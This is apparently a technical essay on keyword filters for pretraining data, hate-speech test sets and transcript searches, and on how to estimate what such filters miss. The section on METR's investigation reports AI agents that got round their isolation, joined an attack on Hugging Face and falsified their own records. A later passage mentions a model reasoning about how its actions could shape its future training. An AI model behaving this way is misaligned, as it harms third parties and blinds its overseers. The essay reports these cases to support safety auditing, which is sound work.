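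Differences of a point or two between the four filters could be chance, so ranking them by these figures would be a mistake. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, two of the filtered models beat the unfiltered one by about five and seven points, a gain with no obvious connection to biology.

All four filtered models also depend on the same blocklist. The table shows what happens when a classifier reverses some of the list's deletions, but not what a classifier would have found among the 375 million documents that the list didn't flag. Finding out would require training another model on data that the classifier had screened in full.

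### A recall test that the list could hardly fail

O'Brien and colleagues measured the blocklist's recall at 98%. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on a larger one. The test documents came from three sources.

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reference texts, mostly scientific papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams | 7,338 | 5,401 |
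| Web pages that the blocklist had already flagged | 1,027 | 6,637 |

On the smaller test set, which leaves out the web pages, the blocklist's recall was 98.02%, so it missed about 194 of 9,782 hazardous documents. With the web pages included, recall rose to 98.21% of 10,809, which is again about 194 misses. The blocklist therefore caught all 1,027 hazardous web pages, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had picked them from pages it had flagged. That was a sensible way to give the classifier practice on the kind of page it would receive, but including those pages raises the blocklist's measured recall without testing what it misses.

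Precision fell for the same reason, since the blocklist had also flagged all the harmless web pages in the larger set. The full collection of about 75,000 flagged pages from which these came is a better guide to precision on web text. Llama classified about 11% of them as hazardous. If they are typical, nearly nine out of ten web pages the blocklist flags are false alarms.

The scientific papers provide a limited test of the keyword list. The researchers held them back when they built the list, so catching them shows that terms from one set of specialist papers also occur in others. But all the hazardous papers come from the same collection and cover the same topics. O'Brien and colleagues added the rewritten papers because hazardous knowledge can appear in other forms. A lecture based on a paper has a different style but probably keeps most of its technical terms.

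The general problem takes one line of algebra. Let $w$ be the share of hazardous documents that use the list's vocabulary, $r_1$ the list's recall on those documents, and $r_2$ its recall on the others. Its true recall is

$$R = w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2$$

A test set gathered by keyword, or from the texts used to build the keyword list, measures only $r_1$, the recall on hazardous documents that use the list's vocabulary. It doesn't measure $r_2$, the recall on those that don't. Suppose $r_1$ is 98% and $r_2$ is 10%. If 95% of hazardous documents use the list's vocabulary, true recall is 94%. If only 60% do, it is 63%. The test gives 98% in both cases, and adding more documents of the same kind makes the estimate of $r_1$ more precise without bringing it closer to true recall.

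Papers are also an easier test because they are long. If specialist writing contains an average of one listed term per 100 words, scattered at random, a 500-word text has a 96% chance of containing at least two, but a 100-word text has only a 26% chance. High recall on papers is therefore weak evidence of high recall on short posts. Length also explains some of the false alarms. If ordinary text contains listed terms at a twentieth of that rate, a 10,000-word document still has a 96% chance of containing at least two.

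O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters' performance on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. With a stricter threshold, their two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. Assuming all of those were hazardous, the keyword list's recall was about 91% if one in 1,000 of the documents it did not flag was also hazardous, and about 51% if one in 100 was.

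The researchers infer from the models' near-chance scores that recall was high enough. These scores are better evidence than the 98%, because a model learns from every document in its training data, whatever words the document uses. But the benchmark's creators wrote questions from some of the papers in the collection that supplied the blocklist, so the scores aren't fully independent of it. If a web page explained hazardous work in practical, everyday language, the blocklist might miss it and the questions might not test what a model learned from it.

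### A filter for writing about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a blocklist to test whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models the same size as those of O'Brien's group, one on ordinary data and one on data with most discussion of AI removed. They did not follow the blocklist with a classifier. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the mid-training data.

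The researchers wrote the list by hand, with 685 entries in nine categories. Any one of 221 entries, such as the names of AI companies and fictional machines, is enough to flag a document. Another 128 refer to intelligent machines and other non-human agents, and these count only if the document also contains one of the remaining 336, which mostly describe harm or hostility. Requiring both lets the filter target hostile portrayals of machines without removing every document that mentions a robot, but it can also flag documents in which the two words are far apart and unrelated.

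To check the list, the team labelled 529 documents. They put 230 of them in the category they most wanted to remove, which was stories and arguments about AI or other non-human beings in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. Most of the 529 came from a search of web text for science-fiction terms or from collections of AI safety writing.

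This check is circular. The 230 documents were easy to find by keyword, and the keyword list was required to catch all of them, so it would score 100% on them whatever it missed elsewhere. A perfect score on a new random sample of 230 target documents would have supported a recall of roughly 99% or more.

Tice and colleagues say that their filter should catch most references to AI but is unsuitable for production because it deletes so much else. For their scientific question, it only had to change the training data substantially, and it evidently did. On questions that offer an AI system a good and a bad course of action, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the bad one 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered data chose it 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%.

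The result doesn't show which deletions mattered. The flagged documents also covered software, ecology, military affairs and other subjects. The filtered model's remaining bad choices might come from documents about AI that the filter missed, or from something else. Adding text worked better than deleting it. When the researchers left the data unfiltered and mixed in about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, bad choices fell to 9% and 6%.

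### A list beside the classifier instead of in front of it

A developer can run a blocklist and a classifier on every document and delete whatever either one flags, rather than using the blocklist to choose what the classifier reads. Suppose the blocklist catches 80% of hazardous documents and the classifier 90%. If the classifier reads only what the blocklist flags, the pair catches between 70% and 80%, depending on how much their misses overlap. If a flag from either is enough for deletion, they catch between 90% and 100%, but the classifier has to read at least every document the blocklist did not flag.

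Anthropic tested the second arrangement in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation searched for strings from a list of named entities and scored each document by how densely the names occurred. The method that needed the most used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules about what to flag. A much smaller language model, which the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples, needed an amount between the two.

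Chen and colleagues scored the methods by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94. They did not score the string match, because its designers meant it to catch only some kinds of harmful text. The team then used the small model to filter the entire training set and trained new language models on what remained. Adding the string match did not consistently help, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents that contained the listed names.

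That result suggests that a list of names adds little to a good classifier. It doesn't show how much more a classifier misses when it processes only the documents a list has selected, because the small model processed every document.

The comparison also shows that a synthetic test set can mislead. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and answers to ordinary science questions as harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this set. But when the team used Sonnet as a second check after the small model, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

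The small model alone gave the best results. At the chosen threshold, the trained model's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

Other teams have also run classifiers on every document. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) filtered an English web collection with a list of 36,289 unsafe words, a list of about 13 million unsafe web domains, and classifiers for toxic and pornographic text. It left out words that would remove too much harmless text and relied on the classifiers to catch the unsafe text that the word list missed as a result. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used no word list for its safety scores. It scored each document with a language model and an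 embedding-based classifier and kept the higher score, so that either could flag the document.

How broad a keyword list should be therefore depends on whether it runs before the classifier or alongside it. A list that selects which documents the classifier reads should be broad, because no later step can recover the documents it misses. A list that runs alongside a classifier can leave out words that would flag too much harmless text, as Jin and colleagues' list does, because the classifier may still catch what the list misses.

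### How common keyword filters are

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts the models by how their developers filtered harmful content. It lists three model families (T5, Falcon and Gemma) under rules such as word lists, four under toxicity classifiers, and ten under "not mentioned".

Keyword filtering may have been used on the training text of fewer than three of these models. Only T5's training data, C4, was clearly filtered by applying a word list to the text itself. Gemma's report mentions only unspecified "heuristics". Jin and colleagues describe the web data behind Falcon as filtered by web address, with a list of unsafe words applied to the addresses.

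The true number could also be much higher, because many developers don't describe their methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier find that newer reports tend to disclose less than older ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fits this trend. It mentions "automated filtering" of sexual content and personal data but gives no method, and it leaves the detection of individual harms to future versions. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety methods, lists keyword matching among established practices. It says that keyword filters easily remove specific facts or events, but that removing abstract ideas and viewpoints requires a trained model.

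### Harmless text that blocklists remove

The best-known example of a filter that removes too much is the word list used to build C4, a text collection that Google researchers released in 2020. They deleted text that contained any word from a public list of offensive terms. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's summary, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this filtering was associated with fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination. A plain word list can't distinguish between an insult, a news report about the insult and a medical article that uses the same word.

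Stranisci and Hardmeier measured a similar effect on five samples of about 100,000 recent web documents each. They identified the people named in the text, looked up their gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. The list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. A list of hate-speech terms removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but two of its five most frequent matches were everyday, non-hateful phrases.

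These percentages don't show how much of the deleted text was harmless. For Western women, the most common occupation among the deleted mentions was pornographic actor, so the filter was partly working as intended. One of the toxicity classifiers also removed more mentions of Western women (0.9%) than of Western men (0.3%). It removed a smaller share of these mentions than the word list did, but the imbalance was proportionally larger.

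The biology blocklist produced false alarms of another kind. O'Brien and colleagues checked random samples of the documents their two-stage filter had deleted and found a news item on oil prices, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software. Non-technical writing about the COVID-19 pandemic was a common cause of these errors. The classifier did not prevent them because the researchers had set its threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a very low score was enough for deletion.

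### When a low-precision list is good enough

A blocklist that flags many harmless documents can still be a sound first stage, because a classifier can then return them to the training data with little extra computing.

Even without a classifier, the false alarms may do little damage. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, deleting every document the list flagged lowered the average score on four general tests by half a point. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the work, the researchers write that results like this made them think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

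*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up a fifth of the training data measured in tokens. The resulting models predicted the remaining kinds of text slightly better than models trained on unfiltered data, but they did worse on biology questions, so the filtering mainly harmed performance on the neighbouring subject. Such a loss may not be visible in an average across subjects, so a developer who wants a model to help biologists should test it on biology.

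Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that with enough pretraining compute, even a poor classifier can filter effectively if its threshold is low enough to flag more text. They also suggest putting recall first, because a model can learn some of a subject from small remnants of it. GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents, only a few of which contained short passages of French.

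Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model matched the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of such papers. The model's original training set had about 20 billion tokens, and the most medical twentieth of it had about a billion. A filter with 99% recall on that billion would miss 10 million tokens, a hundred times the amount used in fine-tuning. This rough comparison overstates the danger, since text scattered through pretraining probably has less effect than the same amount concentrated at the end, and predicting the style of medical papers isn't the same as knowing medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on exam questions instead, and the models still scored below the unfiltered model after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers on hazardous topics.

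Low precision is not itself evidence of high recall. A list can flag a tenth of the web and still miss the documents it is meant to catch, if the extra terms only bring in more pandemic news. Defending a broad list therefore requires testing its recall on documents collected without using the list, its source texts or similar keywords.

Maini and colleagues show one way to get test documents that weren't chosen by keyword. They had a language model rate a subset of general web text for safety and held back some of the ratings to test their classifiers. Testing a blocklist on those documents could reveal harmful ones it misses. The method depends on the rating model's judgement, and it works less well for rare subjects, because a general sample may contain only a handful of relevant pages. It also helps only with documents whose content is recognisably harmful. O'Brien and colleagues found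 that filtering appears insufficient to prevent some behaviours, such as producing toxic text.

O'Brien and colleagues could have partly checked what their keyword list missed by running their classifier on one in every 100 documents the list did not flag. This would have added about a tenth to the classifier's work on the pretraining data. The classifier might miss some of the same documents, though, because it was trained largely on the same papers used to build the list.

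## Collecting test prompts and searching transcripts by keyword

Abusive posts and dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text, so a team that needs a few thousand of them to test a model has to search for them. Investigators looking for misbehaviour in the records of AI agents have the same problem. If either group starts with a keyword search, that search affects how many examples they find and the test scores and frequency estimates they calculate from those examples.

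### Why collections of abuse start from keywords

Random sampling is expensive when the target is rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Murthy and colleagues paid about $5,000 for labels on 9,667 tweets. Their final data set contains about 667 hateful tweets. At the same price per label, finding that many by random sampling would cost about $11,500 if 3% of tweets were hateful, and $345,000 if 0.1% were.

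The usual shortcut is to search for posts that contain a word from a list of slurs and insults, then label a random sample of the matches. Every hateful example in the resulting collection contains a listed word. Wiegand and colleagues call such abuse *explicit*. *Implicit* abuse works by other means, such as sarcasm or a stereotype, so a search for slurs would miss a sentence like "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman".

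Lawyers looking for evidence and medical researchers reviewing studies also start with keyword searches. Rahman and colleagues note that both groups search very broadly to miss as little as possible. Hate-word lists tend to favour precision instead, so that annotators spend less time on harmless posts.

### Words for insults and words for topics

Not every keyword search selects explicit cases. Wiegand and colleagues compared six collections of posts, which they name after their creators or, in one case, the competition site Kaggle. For three collections, the creators took a random sample and added some likely abuse, for example by including more posts from blocked users. For the other three, they chose topics or search terms that tend to attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues counted how many of the abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. They also trained the same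 simple classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out posts from that collection and on the other five. The scores are F1 in per cent, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes, and the last column gives the mean score on the other five collections.

| Collection | Sampling | Abusive posts with an abusive word | F1, same collection | F1, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | random, boosted | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
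| Founta (Twitter) | random, boosted | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (mixed) | random, boosted | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner (mixed) | by topic | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | by topic | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | by topic | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

The collections sampled by topic contained more implicit abuse. Differences between websites may explain part of this, but the gap is also large between the two Twitter collections. A search for a subject that attracts abuse can return insults in any wording, including those that a search for slurs would miss because they contain none.

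Searching by topic inflates scores in another way. The Waseem collection contains many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so words such as "football" and "announcer" occur almost only in its abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues took a classifier trained on this collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, when at most about 5% were. Removing 25 topic words from the collection lowered the classifier's score from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

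Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the collection, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising one person's style. Limiting the number of posts per author would reduce this problem, and testing on a collection from another source would expose it.

### Choosing examples with several classifiers

Rahman and colleagues replaced the word list with *pooling*, a method that organisers of search-engine tests have used for decades. They collected a large random sample of tweets and trained five kinds of classifier on each of five earlier hate-speech collections. A tweet went into the pool if any of these classifiers scored it above a threshold. They then drew tweets from the pool at random for people to label, because taking only the highest-scoring ones had produced less varied hate speech.

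About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, a rate similar to that of some keyword-built collections. To measure variety, the researchers used *relative coverage*, the number of hateful posts without a listed hate word divided by the number with one. Relative coverage was 14.6% in their collection (about 85 tweets without a listed word and 582 with one), compared with 10.4% in an earlier collection that combined keywords with random sampling.

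They give four keyword-built collections a relative coverage of 0%, reasoning that a search for hate words can return only text that contains them. This is probably wrong for the Waseem tweets, which were collected through topic searches. Wiegand and colleagues found an abusive word in fewer than half of the abusive tweets in that collection. The two groups used different word lists, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

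Pooling also limits recall. At least four of the five collections used to train the classifiers came from keyword searches, so they probably contained few examples of some kinds of hate. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, but they labelled no tweets from below the threshold and give no miss rate for the pool. The true share of hateful tweets without a listed word could therefore be much higher than they report.

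They also simulated *active learning*, in which a classifier chooses the next tweet to label and learns from each answer. The classifier found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half as many labels. But the simulation used only tweets already in the pool, so the 80% doesn't account for hateful tweets that pooling had missed.

### How the selection changes a test score

Rahman and colleagues trained three classifiers on four-fifths of their tweets, then tested them separately on the remaining tweets with and without a listed hate word. One classifier was BERT, a language model that researchers often used for classification at the time, and the other two were older kinds of neural network.

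| Classifier | Hateful tweets caught, listed word | Hateful tweets caught, no listed word | Harmless tweets passed, listed word | Harmless tweets passed, no listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.6% | 26.7% | 83.0% | 96.3% |
| LSTM | 31.1% | 13.3% | 89.4% | 96.3% |
| BiLSTM | 33.6% | 6.7% | 86.3% | 97.6% |

All three caught a much smaller share of the hateful tweets that lacked a listed word. A test set built from a hate-word list would leave those tweets out and overstate how much hate a classifier catches. It would also overstate how often the classifier flags harmless text, because harmless tweets that contain slurs are the easiest to misjudge.

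The evidence for the first effect is limited. Only 15 hateful tweets in the test set contained no listed word, and BERT detected four of them. With so few tweets, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. The labels are also uncertain, since annotators agreed only 72% of the time.

In this data, the overstatement is only about three points. BERT caught 54.6% of the hateful tweets that contained a listed word and 51.5% of all hateful tweets. If half of all hateful tweets lacked a listed word and BERT's rates for tweets with and without one stayed the same, it would catch only about 41% overall. The size of the overstatement therefore depends on the share of implicit cases in real use, which a test built from keywords can't measure.

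The same reasoning applies to *red-team prompts*, requests that testers use to find out whether an AI assistant can be made to do something harmful. Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests that name the harm and 60% of those that only imply it. A test set collected by searching chat logs for the names of weapons and drugs would give a refusal rate of about 95%. If 40% of the harmful requests in real use only implied the harm, the assistant would refuse just 81% of all harmful requests.

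*Implicitly abusive language*, a position paper on abuse detection, argues for dividing implicit abuse into subtypes and studying each separately. A tester could do the same with prompts, collecting examples of each type and reporting a score for each, so that a high score on explicit requests couldn't hide a low score on another type.

### How METR chose which transcripts to read

Missed results matter more directly in searches of agent transcripts, because investigators want to find every serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates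 AI models, studied the incident. Unusually, the report documents two keyword searches and measures how much each one missed.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The investigators also had a copy of the message board the agents had used. They drew 100 random messages from it and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack. The investigators could trace only three of those to the 285 transcripts, and OpenAI later traced six.

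OpenAI then repeated the check on 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and 25% of those came from agents in the set. The true share was probably slightly higher because the tracing missed some matches. The keyword search had therefore missed the transcripts behind roughly 70 to 75% of the attack messages.

For the second search, OpenAI searched the same set of tests for transcripts containing the board's storage address and found 1,196. The investigators checked this larger collection against another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and the likely author in six more, leaving one message unexplained. METR concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. It estimates that the transcripts record a little over 90% of the activity, because many have gaps or end early.

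The second search worked because agents had to use that address to reach the board, however they phrased their messages. A string that an action requires is a much more reliable search term than a word somebody might use to describe the action. But vocabulary can't fully explain why the first search did badly, since its list of signs included the same address. How OpenAI combined the signs, or which transcripts it searched, must also have mattered.

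The high coverage also applies only to that board. Agents exchanged some messages elsewhere, and searching for the address would miss any agent that used only another channel. The two searches together found about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 of the original 285 were not among the 1,196.

After working with the 285 transcripts, the investigators warned OpenAI that they might be missing important events. With the larger set, they filled several gaps in the timeline and learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. Few investigators could repeat this kind of check, because it needs a second record of the same events, independent of the transcripts.

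### When a language model reads everything

The 1,300 transcripts were still too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. So METR had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search them all twelve times, for a different behaviour each time. For every stretch of text, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote summaries for the investigators. METR estimates the whole investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits.

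Having a model read everything removes the keyword stage within each transcript, but the model can still overlook things. An early sweep missed the falsified records because it asked the model about deception rather than tampering. After the investigators came across some examples, they added a sweep for tampering, and follow-up work on its results found at least 96 cases.

METR gives no miss rate for the sweeps. It says its scans for deception can't rule out clearer or more serious examples, especially if there were only a few. It also warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that some of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model.

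False alarms also matter when a model reads a large archive. When Tchuindjo and colleagues screened a chat archive for errors by the assistant, a small model flagged 2.9% of the conversations. If it had wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, about a third of its flags would have been mistakes.

Reading without a fixed question can turn up behaviour that nobody thought to search for. Two researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe such a case in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). While reviewing transcripts from standard tests, they noticed that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might influence its later training. They had not tried to provoke this, and the test environments did not mention training. Once someone has noticed such behaviour, they can write search terms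 for it, but terms taken from the first few examples will tend to find more cases with the same wording.

### What a prevalence figure from a keyword search means

*Prevalence* is the share of a whole collection that has some property, such as the share of conversations in which an assistant deceives its user. Suppose a keyword search of a million conversations returns 2,000, and reviewers confirm deception in 500 of them. The search's precision, the share of matches that reviewers confirmed, is 25%. Precision doesn't measure how common deception is in the collection, and a narrower list of terms could raise precision while finding fewer cases.

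Collections built by keyword search can contain a much higher share of hate speech than the platform they came from. In the four Twitter collections that Rahman and colleagues class as keyword-built, between 5.8% and 31% of the tweets were hateful, while the estimates for Twitter as a whole were at most 3%.

Dividing the 500 confirmed cases by the full million gives 0.05%, which is a lower bound on prevalence if the reviewers' confirmations are correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the true prevalence, $r$ the recall of the keyword stage and $s$ the reviewers' recall on what they receive, the expected share of confirmed cases is

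$$\hat{\pi}=\pi\,r\,s$$

With perfect reviewers, a measured rate of 0.05% implies a true prevalence of 0.1% if the search found half of all cases, and 1% if it found one in twenty. Without measuring $r$, we can't tell which is right. The search can show that the behaviour occurs and provide examples to study, but finding no cases is weak evidence that there are none.

Keyword searches allow sound comparisons between models or periods only if recall is similar on both sets of conversations. If two assistants deceive users equally often, but the search terms match 60% of one assistant's deceptive conversations and 20% of the other's, the first will appear three times as deceptive. Similarly, if the measured rate of deception falls after an update, the new model may deceive less, or it may use different words.

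Recall applies only to what the investigators measured. OpenAI checked 2,000 messages and found that the 285 transcripts contained about a quarter of the attack *messages*. Multiplying the number of attacking *agents* in that set by four would not give a reliable total, because some agents wrote far more than others.

The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on the denominator. METR estimates that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had found the board joined it, or 58%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so those 700 agents are at most a few per cent of the total. That lower figure could be an underestimate, because an agent that took part without using the board might not appear in the data.

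## Estimating what the first stage discarded

A keyword search count can be converted to a true total only if the first stage's recall is known, and estimating that recall requires evidence from outside the search results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels on kept documents aren't enough, however many there are. Their proof compares the real collection with an imaginary one that has the same kept documents but in which every discarded document is relevant. A reviewer who reads only kept documents can't tell the two apart, so must report the same upper limit on misses for both. To be correct for the imaginary collection, that limit must be as large as the whole discarded set.

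### Planting known items

Planting test items takes the least reading. The investigator starts with documents already known to be relevant, has a language model write paraphrases, translations and versions that only imply the content, and counts how many of the new versions the first stage keeps. A blocklist or an n-gram rule can run on these versions directly. For BM25 with a cut-off, they have to go into the real collection first, because a document's place in the top 1,000 depends on its competitors. (Someone must then remember to take them out, especially if the collection is training data.)

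The test gives a separate recall figure for each kind of wording. As with the biology blocklist, overall recall also depends on how common each kind is among the relevant documents in the collection. The test can't measure this, because the investigator chose how many versions of each kind to write. It is still useful for finding specific weaknesses in a filter, such as dropping every translation.

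Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari distinguish two ways of scoring such a test. One is the average share of versions that the first stage drops, and the other is the share of items for which it drops at least one version. If a filter drops exactly one of the five versions of every item, the first score is 20% and the second is 100%. The second, stricter score is more suitable for a filter that has to stop people who can try several wordings.

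They also show how to put a confidence limit on the average by testing one randomly chosen version of each item. If the first stage keeps all the chosen versions of 300 items, the true average is at most 1.2%, with 97.5% confidence. This limit covers only the rewriting method fixed beforehand. It also assumes that the 300 original items are a random sample of all relevant documents. Items found by a keyword search are not a random sample, and using them would make the test circular, like the recall tests of the blocklists for biology and AI.

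Using real documents avoids the problem of artificial wording. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes the Target method, in which a person first reads documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones. The search then starts without any information about those ten and continues until it has found them all. A search with a recall of 70% would find all ten only 2.8% of the time ($0.7^{10}$), so finding them is good evidence of higher recall. The rarer relevant documents are, the more reading the method requires. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, a person has to read about 100,000 to find ten.

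### Reading a random sample of the discarded set

Lawyers who search large archives use the word *elusion* for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains. A reviewer can estimate elusion for a first stage by reading a random sample of the documents it discarded. This requires no assumptions about how relevant documents are worded. But when relevant documents are rare, a sample small enough to read may provide very little information.

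If a share $p$ of the discarded documents is relevant, the chance that $n$ random documents include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Finding none therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, every value of $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For a sample of 3,000 documents, this limit is about 0.1%, which is 100,000 documents in a discarded set of 100 million. If the search found 5,000 relevant documents, its recall could be as low as 5,000 out of 105,000, or just under 5%.

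The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with the same discarded set and the same 5,000 finds. In every row, the sample contains no relevant documents.

| Discarded documents read | Relevant documents that may remain | Lowest recall consistent with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 994,000 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 99,800 | 4.8% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| 60,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
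| 540,000 | 555 | 90% |

These upper limits are the lowest possible for each sample size, because they apply when the sample contains no relevant documents. If the sample of 3,000 contained one, the limit would rise from about 100,000 to about 158,000.

Choosing the documents more cleverly doesn't avoid this much reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider methods that give a valid limit on the number of misses wherever the relevant documents lie, and that usually succeed when no relevant documents were discarded. To rule out $m$ or more misses among $N$ discarded documents, any such method has to read a number of documents proportional to $N/m$, even if it picks each one based on what it has already read.

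Small samples work much better when relevant documents are common. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, the first stage keeps 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A reviewer reads 300 of the 70,000 discarded sentences and finds nothing relevant, so the discarded set contains at most 853 relevant sentences. The reviewer also reads 500 of the kept sentences and finds 100 relevant ones, so the kept set contains at least 4,983. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 out of 5,836, or 85%, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. The sample of 300 is enough because roughly one sentence in 17 is relevant.

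Sampling the kept set matters here because nobody has reviewed all of it, and a limit on misses alone can be misleading. For example, if 1% of a collection is relevant and the relevant documents missed by the first stage make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could still be as low as 50%.

Legal reviewers have often used a fixed sample size instead of calculating the size they need. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin doesn't apply to recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than people assume. Such a sample may reveal a major failure but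 can't guarantee success.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that reporting a single best estimate of recall gives people who test their own search a reason to read less, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document. Someone who reads ten discarded documents and finds nothing relevant can report an estimated recall of 100%. The lower confidence limit on recall removes that incentive because it falls as the sample shrinks.

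A language model can make larger samples practical. Tchuindjo and colleagues ran one over half a million conversations, so a sample of 60,000 is realistic. But the model's reading errors affect the estimate. If it recognises only 60% of relevant documents, the upper limit on elusion has to be divided by 0.6. If it wrongly flags one document in 1,000, it will produce about three false finds in a sample of 3,000, which would suggest 100,000 misses in the discarded set. People should therefore check the documents that the model flags, as well as some that it doesn't.

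Investigators also cannot use the same sample both to improve a keyword list and to test it. If they add vocabulary from the missed documents to the list, the new list will do well on that sample because it was built from it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample to certify the new version. Investigators can test several candidate lists if they fix them all in advance, but each needs a stricter limit. Ruling out elusion above 1% takes 299 documents for a single list and 528 for each of ten lists.

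### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

An embedding search or a classifier can score the discarded documents and show where misses are most likely. Reviewers then read more documents with high scores and correct for this by weighting. A document that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 documents. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting document $i$, the estimated number of misses is

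$$\widehat{M}=\sum_{i\ \text{relevant}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum runs over the relevant documents in the sample. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Bron and colleagues describe a system, AutoStop, that uses it to decide when a review can end. AutoStop ranks all the documents with a classifier and gives those near the top a greater chance of selection.

Suppose an embedding search gives high scores to one million of the 100 million discarded documents. Reviewers read 2,000 of that million and 1,000 of the other 99 million. They find 40 relevant documents among the 2,000 and none among the 1,000. Reviewers read one in every 500 high-scoring documents, so each of the 40 represents 500, and the estimate is 20,000 misses. If the original search found 5,000 relevant documents, its estimated recall is 5,000 out of 25,000, or 20%. Sampling high-scoring documents more heavily helps reveal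 this failure, because a simple random sample of 3,000 discarded documents would probably have contained none of the misses.

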